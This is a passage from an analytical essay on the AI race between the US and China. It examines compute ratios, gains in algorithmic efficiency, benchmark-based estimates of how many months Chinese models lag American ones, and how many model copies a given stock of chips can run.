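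Comparing OpenAI's GPT-4 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro shows how large these gains are in total. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), says that V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token, and was pre-trained on 33 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, a common rule of thumb, that took 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations. GPT-4, from March 2023, was the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, according to Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. Although pre-training compute was about the same, Epoch AI scores GPT-4 at 126 on its capabilities index and V4-Pro at 149. Three years of better methods thus added 23 points, a large gain on a scale where the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Some of that gain came from outside pre-training,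 since V4-Pro also had much more training afterwards and reasons at length before answering.

### The DeepSeek-V3 calculation

Amodei used his 4x estimate in a three-step calculation to argue that DeepSeek-V3, the cheap model from December 2024, was not unusual.

1. Anthropic had trained its own comparable model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 9 to 12 months earlier. At 4x a year, the cost of a given quality falls by a factor of 2.8 to 4 in that time, which Amodei rounds to 3 to 4.
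2. DeepSeek-V3 was the weaker model. Amodei supposes that it was 2x lower on the scaling curve, so that a model of its quality would have cost half as much as Sonnet even at the earlier date.
3. Four times two is eight. A model like DeepSeek-V3 should therefore have cost about an eighth as much as the American models of a year before.

DeepSeek reported that its training run took 2.788 million H800 chip-hours, and Allen puts the cost at $5.576 million, at $2 an hour. Amodei says only that Sonnet cost "a few $10M's". That is about 5.4 times as much as DeepSeek's run if he means $30 million, and about 9 times as much if he means $50 million. Amodei concludes that DeepSeek was "on-trend at best".

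Amodei's weakest number is the 2x for DeepSeek-V3's lower quality, which he introduces with "let's say" and considers generous to DeepSeek. Epoch AI's index puts DeepSeek-V3 at 133.1, above the June 2024 version of Sonnet (130.0) and slightly below the October version (134.3). The range for DeepSeek-V3 includes both scores. If the models were equally good, the 2x no longer applies and the expected saving is only 3 to 4x, so DeepSeek did better than the trend. Amodei could reply that Sonnet was much better at real-world coding, which a broad index may not capture.

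With a yearly rate of 2.8x instead of 4x, the same steps give an expected saving of 4.3 to 5.6x. The comparison also depends on which American model one picks. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares DeepSeek-V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or worse and took 30.84 million hours on H100s, chips with the same peak speed as the H800. Llama took 11 times as many hours as DeepSeek-V3 but was released only five months earlier, and five months of progress at 4x a year would explain only a factor of 1.8. DeepSeek was therefore far more efficient than Meta, whether or not it was more efficient than Anthropic.

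Amodei's broader point holds despite these objections. The cost of reaching a given quality normally falls a lot each year, so a cheap model doesn't show that chips have stopped mattering. But his figures are too imprecise to show whether DeepSeek only kept up with the trend or beat it by a factor of two.

### From a compute ratio to a lag in months

Amodei compared a new model with older ones, so he needed only the rate at which methods improve. Comparing two developers on the same date also requires the growth of the leader's compute. Multiplying the two gives the growth of effective compute, a measure that treats better methods as equivalent to more chips.

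Suppose the leader's effective compute grows by a factor G each year, and a rival always has 1/R as much. The rival is behind by the time the leader took to grow by a factor of R. If that time is T years, then G^T = R, and so:

T = ln R / ln G

If the leader's training compute grows 4x a year and its methods improve 4x a year, G is 16. A fivefold compute advantage then puts the follower 7 months behind, a tenfold advantage 10 months, and each further doubling adds 3 months. The next table gives the lag in months for other values of G and for four ratios from the estimates for late 2026: OpenAI or Anthropic against ByteDance's Seed (5), the two countries by user (8), their five best-equipped developers (10), and OpenAI or Anthropic against DeepSeek (50).

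| Yearly growth of effective compute (G) | R = 5 | R = 8 | R = 10 | R = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (compute 4x, methods unchanged) | 14 | 18 | 20 | 34 |
| 8.6 (compute 4.1x, methods 2.1x) | 9 | 12 | 13 | 22 |
| 16 (compute 4x, methods 4x) | 7 | 9 | 10 | 17 |
| 32 (compute 4x, methods 8x) | 6 | 7 | 8 | 14 |

If the United States keeps eight times as much compute as China, its lead in months stays the same. The lead keeps growing only if the ratio does, and the effect is small. Raising the ratio from six to one to eight to one adds little more than a month when effective compute grows 16-fold a year (G = 16). Scott Alexander equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years, which assumes that effective compute grows by a factor of only 3 to 10 a year.

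The lag also gets shorter when progress speeds up, even if the rival gains no ground. At a G of 256, a tenfold advantage would amount to a 5-month lead. The leader would still have ten times the effective compute, and if Amodei is right about undergraduates and PhDs, models a few months apart could differ greatly in usefulness. If China is "only months behind", the size of the gap depends on how much models improve in those months.

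The formula assumes that both sides use equally good methods and put the same share of their compute into the models they release, but neither assumption is quite true. Secret methods lengthen the lag, while distillation and published research shorten it. A smaller company can also put a larger share of its compute into final training runs, though it then runs fewer experiments. With Denain and Wu's shares for MiniMax and OpenAI (22.6 and 9.6 percent), a tenfold difference in R&D compute becomes a 4.2-fold difference in compute for final runs, and the lag at a G of 16 falls from 10 months to about 6.

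### Why the gap can shrink while the lag stays the same

Pilz, Heim and Brown separate two effects of falling costs. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given level of performance. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a model that classified 93 percent of a standard set of images correctly, and by 2021 it cost $5. The performance effect is that every developer gets a better model for the same money, including those that spend the most. The leaders therefore discover each new capability first, and followers reach it later.

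The paper's basic model, whose assumptions are later relaxed, assumes that each developer's spending stays constant, that all benefit equally from better methods, and that each uses only the models it trains itself. Leaders have raised their spending faster than others and kept some methods secret, which widens the gap. Open-weight models and theft narrow it. A ceiling on performance also narrows it, because other developers can keep improving after the leader reaches the ceiling. For example, programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, and further improvement has hardly mattered since.

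Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson think something like a ceiling applies to AI models generally. They compare a leader whose training compute grows fivefold a year with a "meek" developer that never spends more than $1,000 on a model. Both benefit from better algorithms (2.8x a year) and cheaper hardware (1.4x), so the meek developer's effective compute grows 3.9x a year and the leader's 14x. The difference in loss between their models widens for a little over three years and then shrinks towards zero. The leader's compute advantage keeps growing, but less and less avoidable error is left to remove.

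This is compatible with the lag formula. In the paper's example, the meek developer takes almost two years to make the progress the leader makes in one. After ten years, its model is nearly five years behind the leader's but has about the same loss.

The contest between the United States and China is easier for the follower because the ratio of their compute is closer to constant. If the United States keeps ten times as much compute, the Chinese model always has 43 percent more avoidable error. But with G at 16, the avoidable error of both models falls by about a third each year, so the absolute difference also shrinks, while the lag stays at ten months.

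Fogelson and colleagues, three of whom wrote *Meek Models*, showed in 2026 that the earlier conclusion depends on how one measures improvement. The leader and follower converge in the long run on any score with an upper limit, even if the leader's budget grows exponentially and the follower's doesn't, but they do not converge on most scores without a limit. When the ratio of their compute is constant, the dividing line is a measure that rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute. The gap stays the same on that measure and grows on any that rises faster.

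If one model gets 99 percent of the steps in a job right and another gets 98 percent, they score almost the same on a test of single steps. But if one failed step ruins the whole job, the first model has about even odds of finishing a job of 69 steps, while the second has the same odds on a job of only 34. In chess, by contrast, the best engines continue to improve, but the extra strength makes no difference against people, because a cheap smartphone can already beat the world champion.

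The convergence argument is therefore strongest for work that only has to be good enough, and weak for very long tasks, direct contests between two models and anything where being first matters. It also depends on the follower continuing to benefit from better methods and hardware, and export controls are meant to deny China the hardware. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that even these controls only delay a rival's progress towards capabilities that have a ceiling, but that they can keep a gap open in capabilities that have none.

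The data that Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson collected are mixed. Models available at a fixed low price had been catching up with the best ones, as the researchers predicted. But when they compared models by number of parameters, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap was constant or growing.

### Whether better methods favour large developers

The lag formula treats a 2x improvement as 2x for everyone. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small models with old and new methods and measuring how much compute each improvement saved. Most improvements saved less than half the compute, whatever the size of the run. The gains also overlapped, so all the improvements together gave 7.9x rather than the 21.7x predicted by multiplying their separate gains.

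The large exception was the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. It was 7.9 times as efficient as the design it replaced at reaching an easy target, and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one that took more compute. If the trend is extended to 1.3 × 10²² operations, the gain is about 350x. That is the team's compute figure for a notable model of 2023, though the largest runs that year used far more. The transformer and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data together account for 88 percent of the efficiency gains (on a logarithmic scale) that the team could reconstruct for 2012 to 2023.

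By these figures, a developer with ten times its rival's compute gained about 2.2 times as much from the design change. A new method of this kind would again favour the Americans. Small developers might also miss it, since its benefits hardly show in small trials.

But Chinese and American developers already use transformers, so this gain no longer separates them. It now affects only the estimate of G. If much of the measured progress in methods came from running the same design at larger scale, an estimate that includes both that progress and the growth of compute counts some of the growth twice. Effective compute would then grow more slowly than 16x a year, and a given compute ratio would mean a longer lead. In the extreme case, where methods add nothing further, a tenfold advantage would mean a lead of 20 months instead of 10.

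That extreme is unlikely, given how far DeepSeek-V4-Pro surpassed GPT-4 on similar pre-training compute. The experiments are also far from current practice, since the largest model had 29 million parameters and none of the methods tested were newer than 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* had too little data to test whether progress depends on scale, so the question is still open for current methods.

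### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Since 2024, developers have added a second stage of training, called reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. RL has produced models that reason at length before they answer. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first of these models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason this way.

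At first, RL made a shortage of compute matter less. In January 2025, Amodei described a "crossover point" at which raising RL spending from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains, so any company with a good pre-trained model could afford them. DeepSeek's R1, which added RL to V3, came out less than a month after V3 and scored 6.6 points higher, almost half a year's progress at the recent pace. Amodei expected the opportunity to close as companies moved to spending hundreds of millions. Consistent with this, DeepSeek's next technical report, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), shows that the company was already spending more than 10 percent as much on RL as on pre-training, and that its results kept improving as it spent more.

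RL also weakens the argument for convergence. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson attribute the shrinking gap to all models learning from the same fixed body of human text. A model that learns from its own attempts can go beyond that text, and the three researchers say they are uncertain whether their result still holds. The clearest evidence on RL and scale comes from board games such as Hex and Connect Four, where playing strength rises steadily with training compute until a program approaches perfect play. Real-world tasks may have no such limit, or one far above the level of today's models.

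A developer can make up for less training by having a model reason longer, which uses more compute on each answer. Speciale, an experimental version of DeepSeek's V3.2 with looser limits on length, roughly matched Google's Gemini 3 Pro in programming contests, with a rating of 2,701 against Gemini's 2,708. But it used 77,000 tokens per problem, compared with Gemini's 22,000. A company short of chips has to use that extra compute on every request. The gains also seem limited, since Fogelson and colleagues report sharply diminishing returns when models get more reasoning time on long tasks.

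### What DeepSeek reports about its own limits

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that money was never the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) says that the company had built a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before the export controls and may owe some of its efficiency to that cluster. Liang has reason to blame the controls for his company's shortcomings, so the technical reports, which link particular weaknesses to compute, are better evidence.

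*DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that DeepSeek's model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models "due to fewer total training FLOPs" (floating-point operations), and that the company planned to scale up pre-training. It also says that open models in general had received too little compute in the later stages of training, and that the gap between open and closed models appeared to be widening.

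The two V4 models make it possible to check what extra compute buys, since the same company trained both with similar methods. By the six-operations rule, V4-Pro used about four times as much pre-training compute as the smaller V4-Flash. Each model's score is for its longest reasoning mode:

| Test | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions (SimpleQA-Verified) | 34.1 | 57.9 |
| Tasks in a computer terminal (Terminal Bench 2.0) | 56.9 | 67.9 |
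| Programming problems (LiveCodeBench) | 91.6 | 93.5 |

The extra compute made a large difference to factual knowledge but very little difference to programming problems, where both models were near the maximum score. Knowledge also depends partly on the number of parameters, so compute alone may not explain the difference in the first row. On the same factual test, V4-Pro also scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (45.3) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (46.2), and below only Gemini 3.1 Pro (75.6). So a shortage of training compute is at most part of the reason one model has less factual knowledge than another.

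*DeepSeek-V4* puts its model 3 to 6 months behind the frontier in reasoning, though ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* says the gap feels longer. At a G of 16, a lag of 3 to 6 months corresponds to a compute ratio of 2 to 4, but the late-2026 ratio of 50 would put DeepSeek 17 months behind. Early in 2025, by contrast, the formula predicted too short a lag. Amodei guessed that DeepSeek's reported 50,000 chips were within a factor of two or three of what the major American companies had. That should have meant a lag of 3 to 5 months, but he judged DeepSeek-V3 to be close to American models 7 to 10 months older.

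## Whether the quality gap followed the compute gap

China's share of the world's AI compute has fallen since 2024, but its best models have not clearly dropped further behind. Most measurements from 2026 put them four to eight months behind the best American models, about the same as in 2025. This is only weak evidence against the idea that chips determine model quality, because the fall in China's share should have added only about two months to the lag, and the measurements differ from one another by more than that.

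### How to measure a lag

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) distinguishes two kinds of lag. The backward-looking lag is the time since American models reached the level Chinese models have today. The forward-looking lag is the time Chinese models will need to reach today's American level. Almost all published figures measure the backward-looking lag, because the forward-looking lag has to be forecast.

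Epoch AI measures the backward-looking lag with its capabilities index. It assumes that each model has a single underlying level of ability, and that each test has a difficulty and a slope, meaning how sharply scores rise with ability. It then fits these values to all the known results, so the models need not have taken the same tests. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese score so far and counts back to the last day when the best American score was no higher, treating differences of up to one point as ties. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the lag averaged 7 months, with a low of 4 months and a high of 14 in May 2024, when a Chinese model first overtook GPT-4. Every model that led the index in those years was American.

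Progress comes in jumps, and the measured lag can change by months depending on how the jumps are treated. In April 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6, which scores 151.6 in Epoch AI's data. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November, scores 153.5. Epoch AI's rule counts the lag from the day before Gemini 3 Pro appeared, which gives five months. Counting from the release of GPT-5, the older model that Kimi K2.6 had overtaken, gives more than eight.

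Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 open-weight models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months and 8 points. But the frontier has risen by 14 points a year, and at that pace 8 points take about seven months. Two published lags may therefore differ by two or three months only because they were calculated differently.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro

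The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI read DeepSeek's own test results as showing that the model was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old.

CAISI treats models as students and test tasks as exam questions. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model solves the task with probability

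p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimated the ability of 35 models by fitting a formula to their results on 16 sets of tests. Under the formula, a model succeeds half the time on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. Ability is scaled so that every additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of success on the same task are about 14 times as high.

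The same difference in ability can look large or small, depending on the test. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 93 percent of the time. But if the task is so easy that V4 Pro already succeeds 96 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 can gain less than 4 points. CAISI's results follow this pattern:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 97% | 100% |
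| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 96% |
| Repairs to real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 81% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set) | 46% | 79% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 44% | 78% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 71% |

Anyone who looked only at the first two rows would conclude that China had nearly caught up.

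Outsiders cannot check PortBench, which CAISI wrote and has not published. CAISI also belongs to the department that enforces the chip controls. When it reported on earlier DeepSeek models in 2025, the Commerce Secretary announced that "American AI dominates", according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. However, CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, and developers cannot train a model on questions they have never seen. The best evidence for the eight-month gap comes from Epoch AI, which uses a different mix of tests and gives V4 Pro a score of 149. GPT-5, the model CAISI considers most similar to V4 Pro, scores one point higher.

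### A gap of 2.7 percent

Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index for 2026 concluded the gap between US and Chinese models had "effectively closed". The evidence came from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. According to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points there in March 2026 and the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464, a difference of 2.7 percent.

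Arena's scores work like chess ratings, in which only the difference between two scores matters, so that percentage means very little. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's score, no vote would change, but the gap would shrink to 1.6 percent. The 39-point difference implies that voters prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time. According to Epoch AI, voters preferred GPT-5 to the smaller, cheaper GPT-5 mini about as often, though the two are more than 4 points apart on Epoch AI's index, or about four months of progress. Arena scores mostly reflect everyday questions, and people asking those often can't tell which of two good models is better.

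The AI Index also says that models from the two countries "have traded the lead multiple times since early 2025". This is hard to reconcile with the State of AI Report, which as of its last update had recorded no Chinese model reaching first place on Arena. The best-known Chinese model to come close is DeepSeek-R1, which trailed OpenAI's o1 by 0.4 percent in February 2025, according to Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026).

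*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence's figure for the performance gap also fell, to 6 percent in June 2026 from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. Such percentages can shrink while the lag in months stays the same, because many tests have a maximum score.

### The models of summer 2026

Two Chinese models from the summer did better than V4 Pro. One was Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares it overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and on hacking to Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The narrowing of the gap from eight months to six is less certain than it looks, because the tests for GLM-5.2 included no abstract puzzles, on which V4 Pro had done badly.

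*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is evidence of a shorter lag, at least in hacking. UK AISI found GLM-5.2 four months behind the frontier on 70 short tasks and up to seven months behind on longer simulated attacks. Open-weight models from January to September 2025 had been 6 to 10 months behind.

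Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed on July 16, and estimates of its lag range from about one month to six. In Moonshot's published results on 35 tests, Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. The oldest of these three models had been out for only seven weeks. But scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 tests concerned images or work as an agent, while none covered hacking, biology or very long documents.

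The estimated lag depends as much on the choice of index as on the choice of tests. On an index from the company Artificial Analysis, which gives 58 percent of its weight to agents and short programming tasks, the analyst scaling01 finds Kimi K3 only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. On Epoch AI's index, scaling01 calculated a preliminary score of 155.5, which places Kimi K3 between American models from February and March 2026. That is a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months, or 6.1 months when comparing the two countries' trend lines instead of individual models.

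Kimi K3 did worst at hacking. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two experiments. In the first, models were given 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser and tried to build working attacks. The best American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In the second, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models between 28 and 29. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the best American model in seven. Chris McGuire, in CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), reads the assessment as showing a lag of about six months in hacking. Kimi K3's overall hacking rating is less certain than those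 of other models because it is based only on the Chrome test.

Only rougher figures are available for the autumn. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, put the performance gap at around 3 percent. In November, Dan Wang's estimate in Freedom Frequency, a judgement rather than a measurement, was six to nine months.

| Chinese models | Source | What was compared | Lag in months |
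|---|---|---|---|
| Best at each date, 2023–2025 | Epoch AI | Index of many tests | 7 on average (4–14) |
| Open-weight models, January–September 2025 | UK AISI | Hacking | 6–10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI | Tests in five fields | about 8 |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI | Overall; hacking | about 6; about 4 |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | UK AISI | Hacking | 4–7 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | scaling01 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2–1.6 |
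| Kimi K3, July 2026 | scaling01 | Estimated score on Epoch AI's index | 4.4–5.3 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | CFR | Hacking | about 6 |

### How three predictions turned out

Heim predicted in his RAND commentary that China would probably match American models during 2025, but on broad measures it did not. At the end of that year the best Chinese model was almost 9 points behind Gemini 3 Pro on Epoch AI's index, and no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released in April. In November CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, then the best Chinese model. The model scored 93 percent on one set of mathematics problems, compared with 92 for GPT-5, but solved only 40 percent of a set of hacking challenges, compared with 74 for GPT-5. Heim's prediction therefore held for exam questions but not for longer practical work, though his main argument does not depend on it.

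Amodei expected the American lead to grow once companies trained models on the next generation of chip clusters. The backward-looking lag doesn't support him so far, but a leap at the frontier doesn't immediately change that measure. Anthropic launched Mythos Preview in April 2026, and scaling01 estimates its score at 161 on Epoch AI's index. Kimi K3's backward-looking lag would be the same if Mythos Preview had scored 200, because Kimi K3 is level with older models. The forward-looking lag does depend on Mythos Preview's score. If the Chinese trend continues, a Chinese model will reach 161 in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview, with a range of about 9 to 14 months. Moonshot's and Z.ai's trends are steeper and give a lag of a little under nine months.

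Some Chinese researchers have leaned towards Amodei's view. Z.ai's chief executive, Tang Jie, said early in 2026 that the gap may be "actually widening". According to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*, researchers from Alibaba, Tencent and other companies at a summit hosted by Tsinghua University put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at less than 20 percent. It is too early to tell whether Amodei's prediction is right.

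The AI Futures Project forecast a lag of three to six months through 2028. This prediction has been the most accurate, since most measurements from 2026 fall within that range or slightly above it. The group expected Chinese chips to be pooled, which has not visibly happened. Its other reason for the forecast, that companies constantly learn one another's methods, fits events better.

### Why the lag did not grow

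China's share of compute by location fell from about 15 percent in 2024 to about 10 percent in later estimates, while the lag stayed at roughly six to eight months. Some of that fall comes from differences in how the shares were estimated. Data from two countries over three years cannot isolate a cause, because chips, methods and policies changed together and there is no third country for comparison. In April 2026 Epoch AI guessed, with low confidence, that the lag had stayed the same because the compute gap had hardly changed.

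Even if the whole fall is real, it should have lengthened the lag by only two months, which measurements this rough could not detect. That figure comes from the lag formula, with effective compute growing 16-fold a year and the American advantage rising from fivefold to eightfold. The steady lag is therefore compatible with the view that compute determines quality. But compute cannot explain the larger swings. By Epoch AI's rule, the lag fell from 14 months in May 2024 to five in April 2026. For compute alone to produce that drop, the American advantage would have had to shrink from about 25-fold to about threefold, but it was probably growing.

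New chips also take time to affect models. They enter use three to six months after sale, a large training run may last three months more, and developers need time for experiments and testing. Kimi K3 therefore mostly reflects the chips of 2025, when the American advantage, counted by user, was probably no more than six to one. If this delay is why the lag has not grown, the lag should start to grow in 2027. Until then, the delay is a reasonable defense of the compute claim.

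Rented and smuggled chips explain part of the steady lag. According to CFR, the White House has stated that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that people familiar with Moonshot's plans expect the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. If so, compute matters a great deal to Chinese developers, and they have had more of it than ownership figures suggest. But these chips can't fully explain the steady lag, because the estimates of compute by user already include rentals and also suggest that the American advantage grew in 2026.

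Training figures suggest that Chinese developers have help beyond general progress in methods. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, about 11 times as many as Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months later and scored only 1.8 points lower. General progress in methods, at 4x to 8x a year, would explain a factor of two or three, leaving a factor of four to six unexplained. That remainder is too large to ignore, although the estimate for GPT-5 is speculative and a large training run does not guarantee a good model. xAI's Grok 4 may have used almost eight times as much compute as GPT-5, yet it scored lower.

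Learning from American models could explain much of how Chinese models have stayed close in quality despite having less compute. Epoch AI guesses, on patchy evidence, that training on a stronger model's outputs reduces the compute a developer needs several times over, though probably not tenfold. CFR reports that Kimi K3 often identifies itself as Claude. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) says Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' outputs. This weakens Amodei's and Anthropic's version of the compute claim, because although American chips still produce the best models, part of the benefit passes to China within months. It does not affect Heim's version, because copying a model's outputs does not give China more chips to run its own models.

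A deeper problem for the claim is that followers can use published and leaked methods. If they need a fixed time to work out how a new kind of model works, and a few months more to train their own, the lag would stay the same whatever the ratio of chips, provided they had enough for the training run. One sign of this is that DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 four months after OpenAI's first reasoning models. Astral Codex Ten also argues that most advances in one country quickly spread to the other. But both sides copy, and copying evidently doesn't replace a developer's own research. MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, which would make little sense if they could just copy the results.

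Skilled staff probably matter less to the trend. China has enough good researchers to reproduce new methods quickly, and it could not have stayed this close without them. But the best-paid jobs are in the United States, where junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Dan Wang says Chinese researchers also move to America because they get more compute there. If he is right, the American advantage in talent depends partly on its advantage in chips. The flow of researchers may be weakening. According to Caixin's summary of the AI Index, the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States fell by 80 percent in 2025, but that drop is too recent to explain models from 2025 and early 2026.

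A better but imperfect test is now under way. Z.ai planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 and missed the date. A source told The Business Times that the delay was partly due to stronger American safeguards against distillation, and that the new limits on rented chips could push the release into 2027. Chinese developers are losing access to American models' outputs and American chips at almost the same time, so if their lag grows in 2027, it will be hard to tell which loss caused it.

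## Running many copies: compute as capacity to use AI

Heim's version of the claim rests on how many copies of a model each country can run, so it doesn't need a gap in model quality. The arithmetic supports him, since eight times the chips can run roughly eight times as many copies of the same model, or about six times as many if memory is the limit. Extra copies can also make up for a weaker model, but mainly in work where someone can easily tell a good result from a bad one.

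### Workers and factories

In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, Heim puts the American advantage in "virtual employees" at roughly ten to one. He expects these employees to work in fields from drug discovery to logistics, and he expects the economic gains to build up over time.

Heim's comparison with factories concerns cost as well as volume. A manufacturer with ten factories spreads its fixed costs over a large output, so it charges less per unit and has room to try new products. An AI developer's main fixed cost is research and training. If development cost $500 million, that would be $50 per user with 10 million users and $500 per user with 1 million. Heim used those two user numbers in an interview around the end of 2024, ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, to explain why a chip shortage tends to last. With fewer users, a developer earns less revenue and collects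 less training data, and it can then afford fewer chips for its next model.

According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Huawei's Ascend 910B was a third as fast as Nvidia's H100 but cost a third as much, so a unit of processing cost about the same. By that measure, Chinese developers are limited more by how few chips they can get than by the price of each one.

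### How many copies a stock of chips can run

To produce one token, a model performs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each active parameter. The number of copies that can run at once is therefore:

copies = usable operations per second / (2 × active parameters × tokens per second per copy)

A million H100s, each with a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, deliver 10²⁰ usable operations a second if inference reaches 10 percent of the peak. One copy of a model with 100 billion active parameters needs 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, or 10¹³ operations a second when writing 50 tokens a second. The million chips can thus run 10 million copies, or ten per chip.

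This number is very sensitive to the assumptions. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* assumes that inference reaches 5 to 30 percent of peak speed, and puts GPT-5's active parameters anywhere from 50 to 300 billion. The table changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Copies on a million H100s |
|---|---|
| Basic case | 10 million |
| 49 billion active parameters, as in DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20 million |
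| 300 billion active parameters | 3.3 million |
| 5 percent of peak speed | 5 million |
| 30 percent of peak speed | 30 million |
| 500 tokens a second per copy | 1 million |

The last row shows that a developer can run fewer copies in exchange for making each one faster. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that at the end of 2027 a leading company will use 6 percent of its compute to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed.

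If both countries run the same model equally well, all these assumptions cancel out and the ratio of copies equals the ratio of compute. A Chinese model with half as many active parameters as its American rival would cut an eightfold American advantage to fourfold. But a model that uses less compute per token can still use more per task if it needs more tokens. DeepSeek's Speciale needed 3.5 times as many tokens per programming problem as Gemini 3 Pro, which would more than cancel the saving from halving the active parameters. American companies can also adopt any efficient method that Chinese developers publish.

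Epoch AI tried two ways of converting copies of a model into an equivalent number of human workers. It estimated that OpenAI's models produced about 19 trillion tokens a day around September 2025. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through the equivalent of 240,000 tokens, so by the first method OpenAI's daily output would equal that of 80 million people. The second method used a set of software tasks, on which GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and a million tokens to do what takes a person an hour. That gives 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI settled on 7 million, with a 90 percent range from 400,000 to about 300 million, and only for tasks that the models can do at all.

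Human supervision may run out before chips do. Tunguz, an investor, describes an OpenAI report in which a 40-fold rise in compute spending yielded three times the work-hours. Over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. Some of the extra spending may have gone into better answers rather than more of them, so the figures don't isolate the value of running more copies. Still, they give reason to doubt that the amount of work done will grow in proportion to the number of chips.

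### When more copies can replace a better model

The two models in the earlier example get 99 and 98 percent of the steps right in a job that one failed step ruins. With 100 steps, the better model finishes 37 percent of such jobs and the weaker one 13 percent. If ten copies of the weaker model try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.133)¹⁰, or 76 percent.

Ten weaker copies therefore beat one better copy, but only if someone can tell which attempt is right. A user who has to pick one at random will be right 13 percent of the time, the same as with a single attempt, despite paying for ten. Voting among the copies works for questions with short answers, as long as the right answer comes up more often than any particular wrong one. It doesn't help with a long report or a large program, because no two attempts will be the same.

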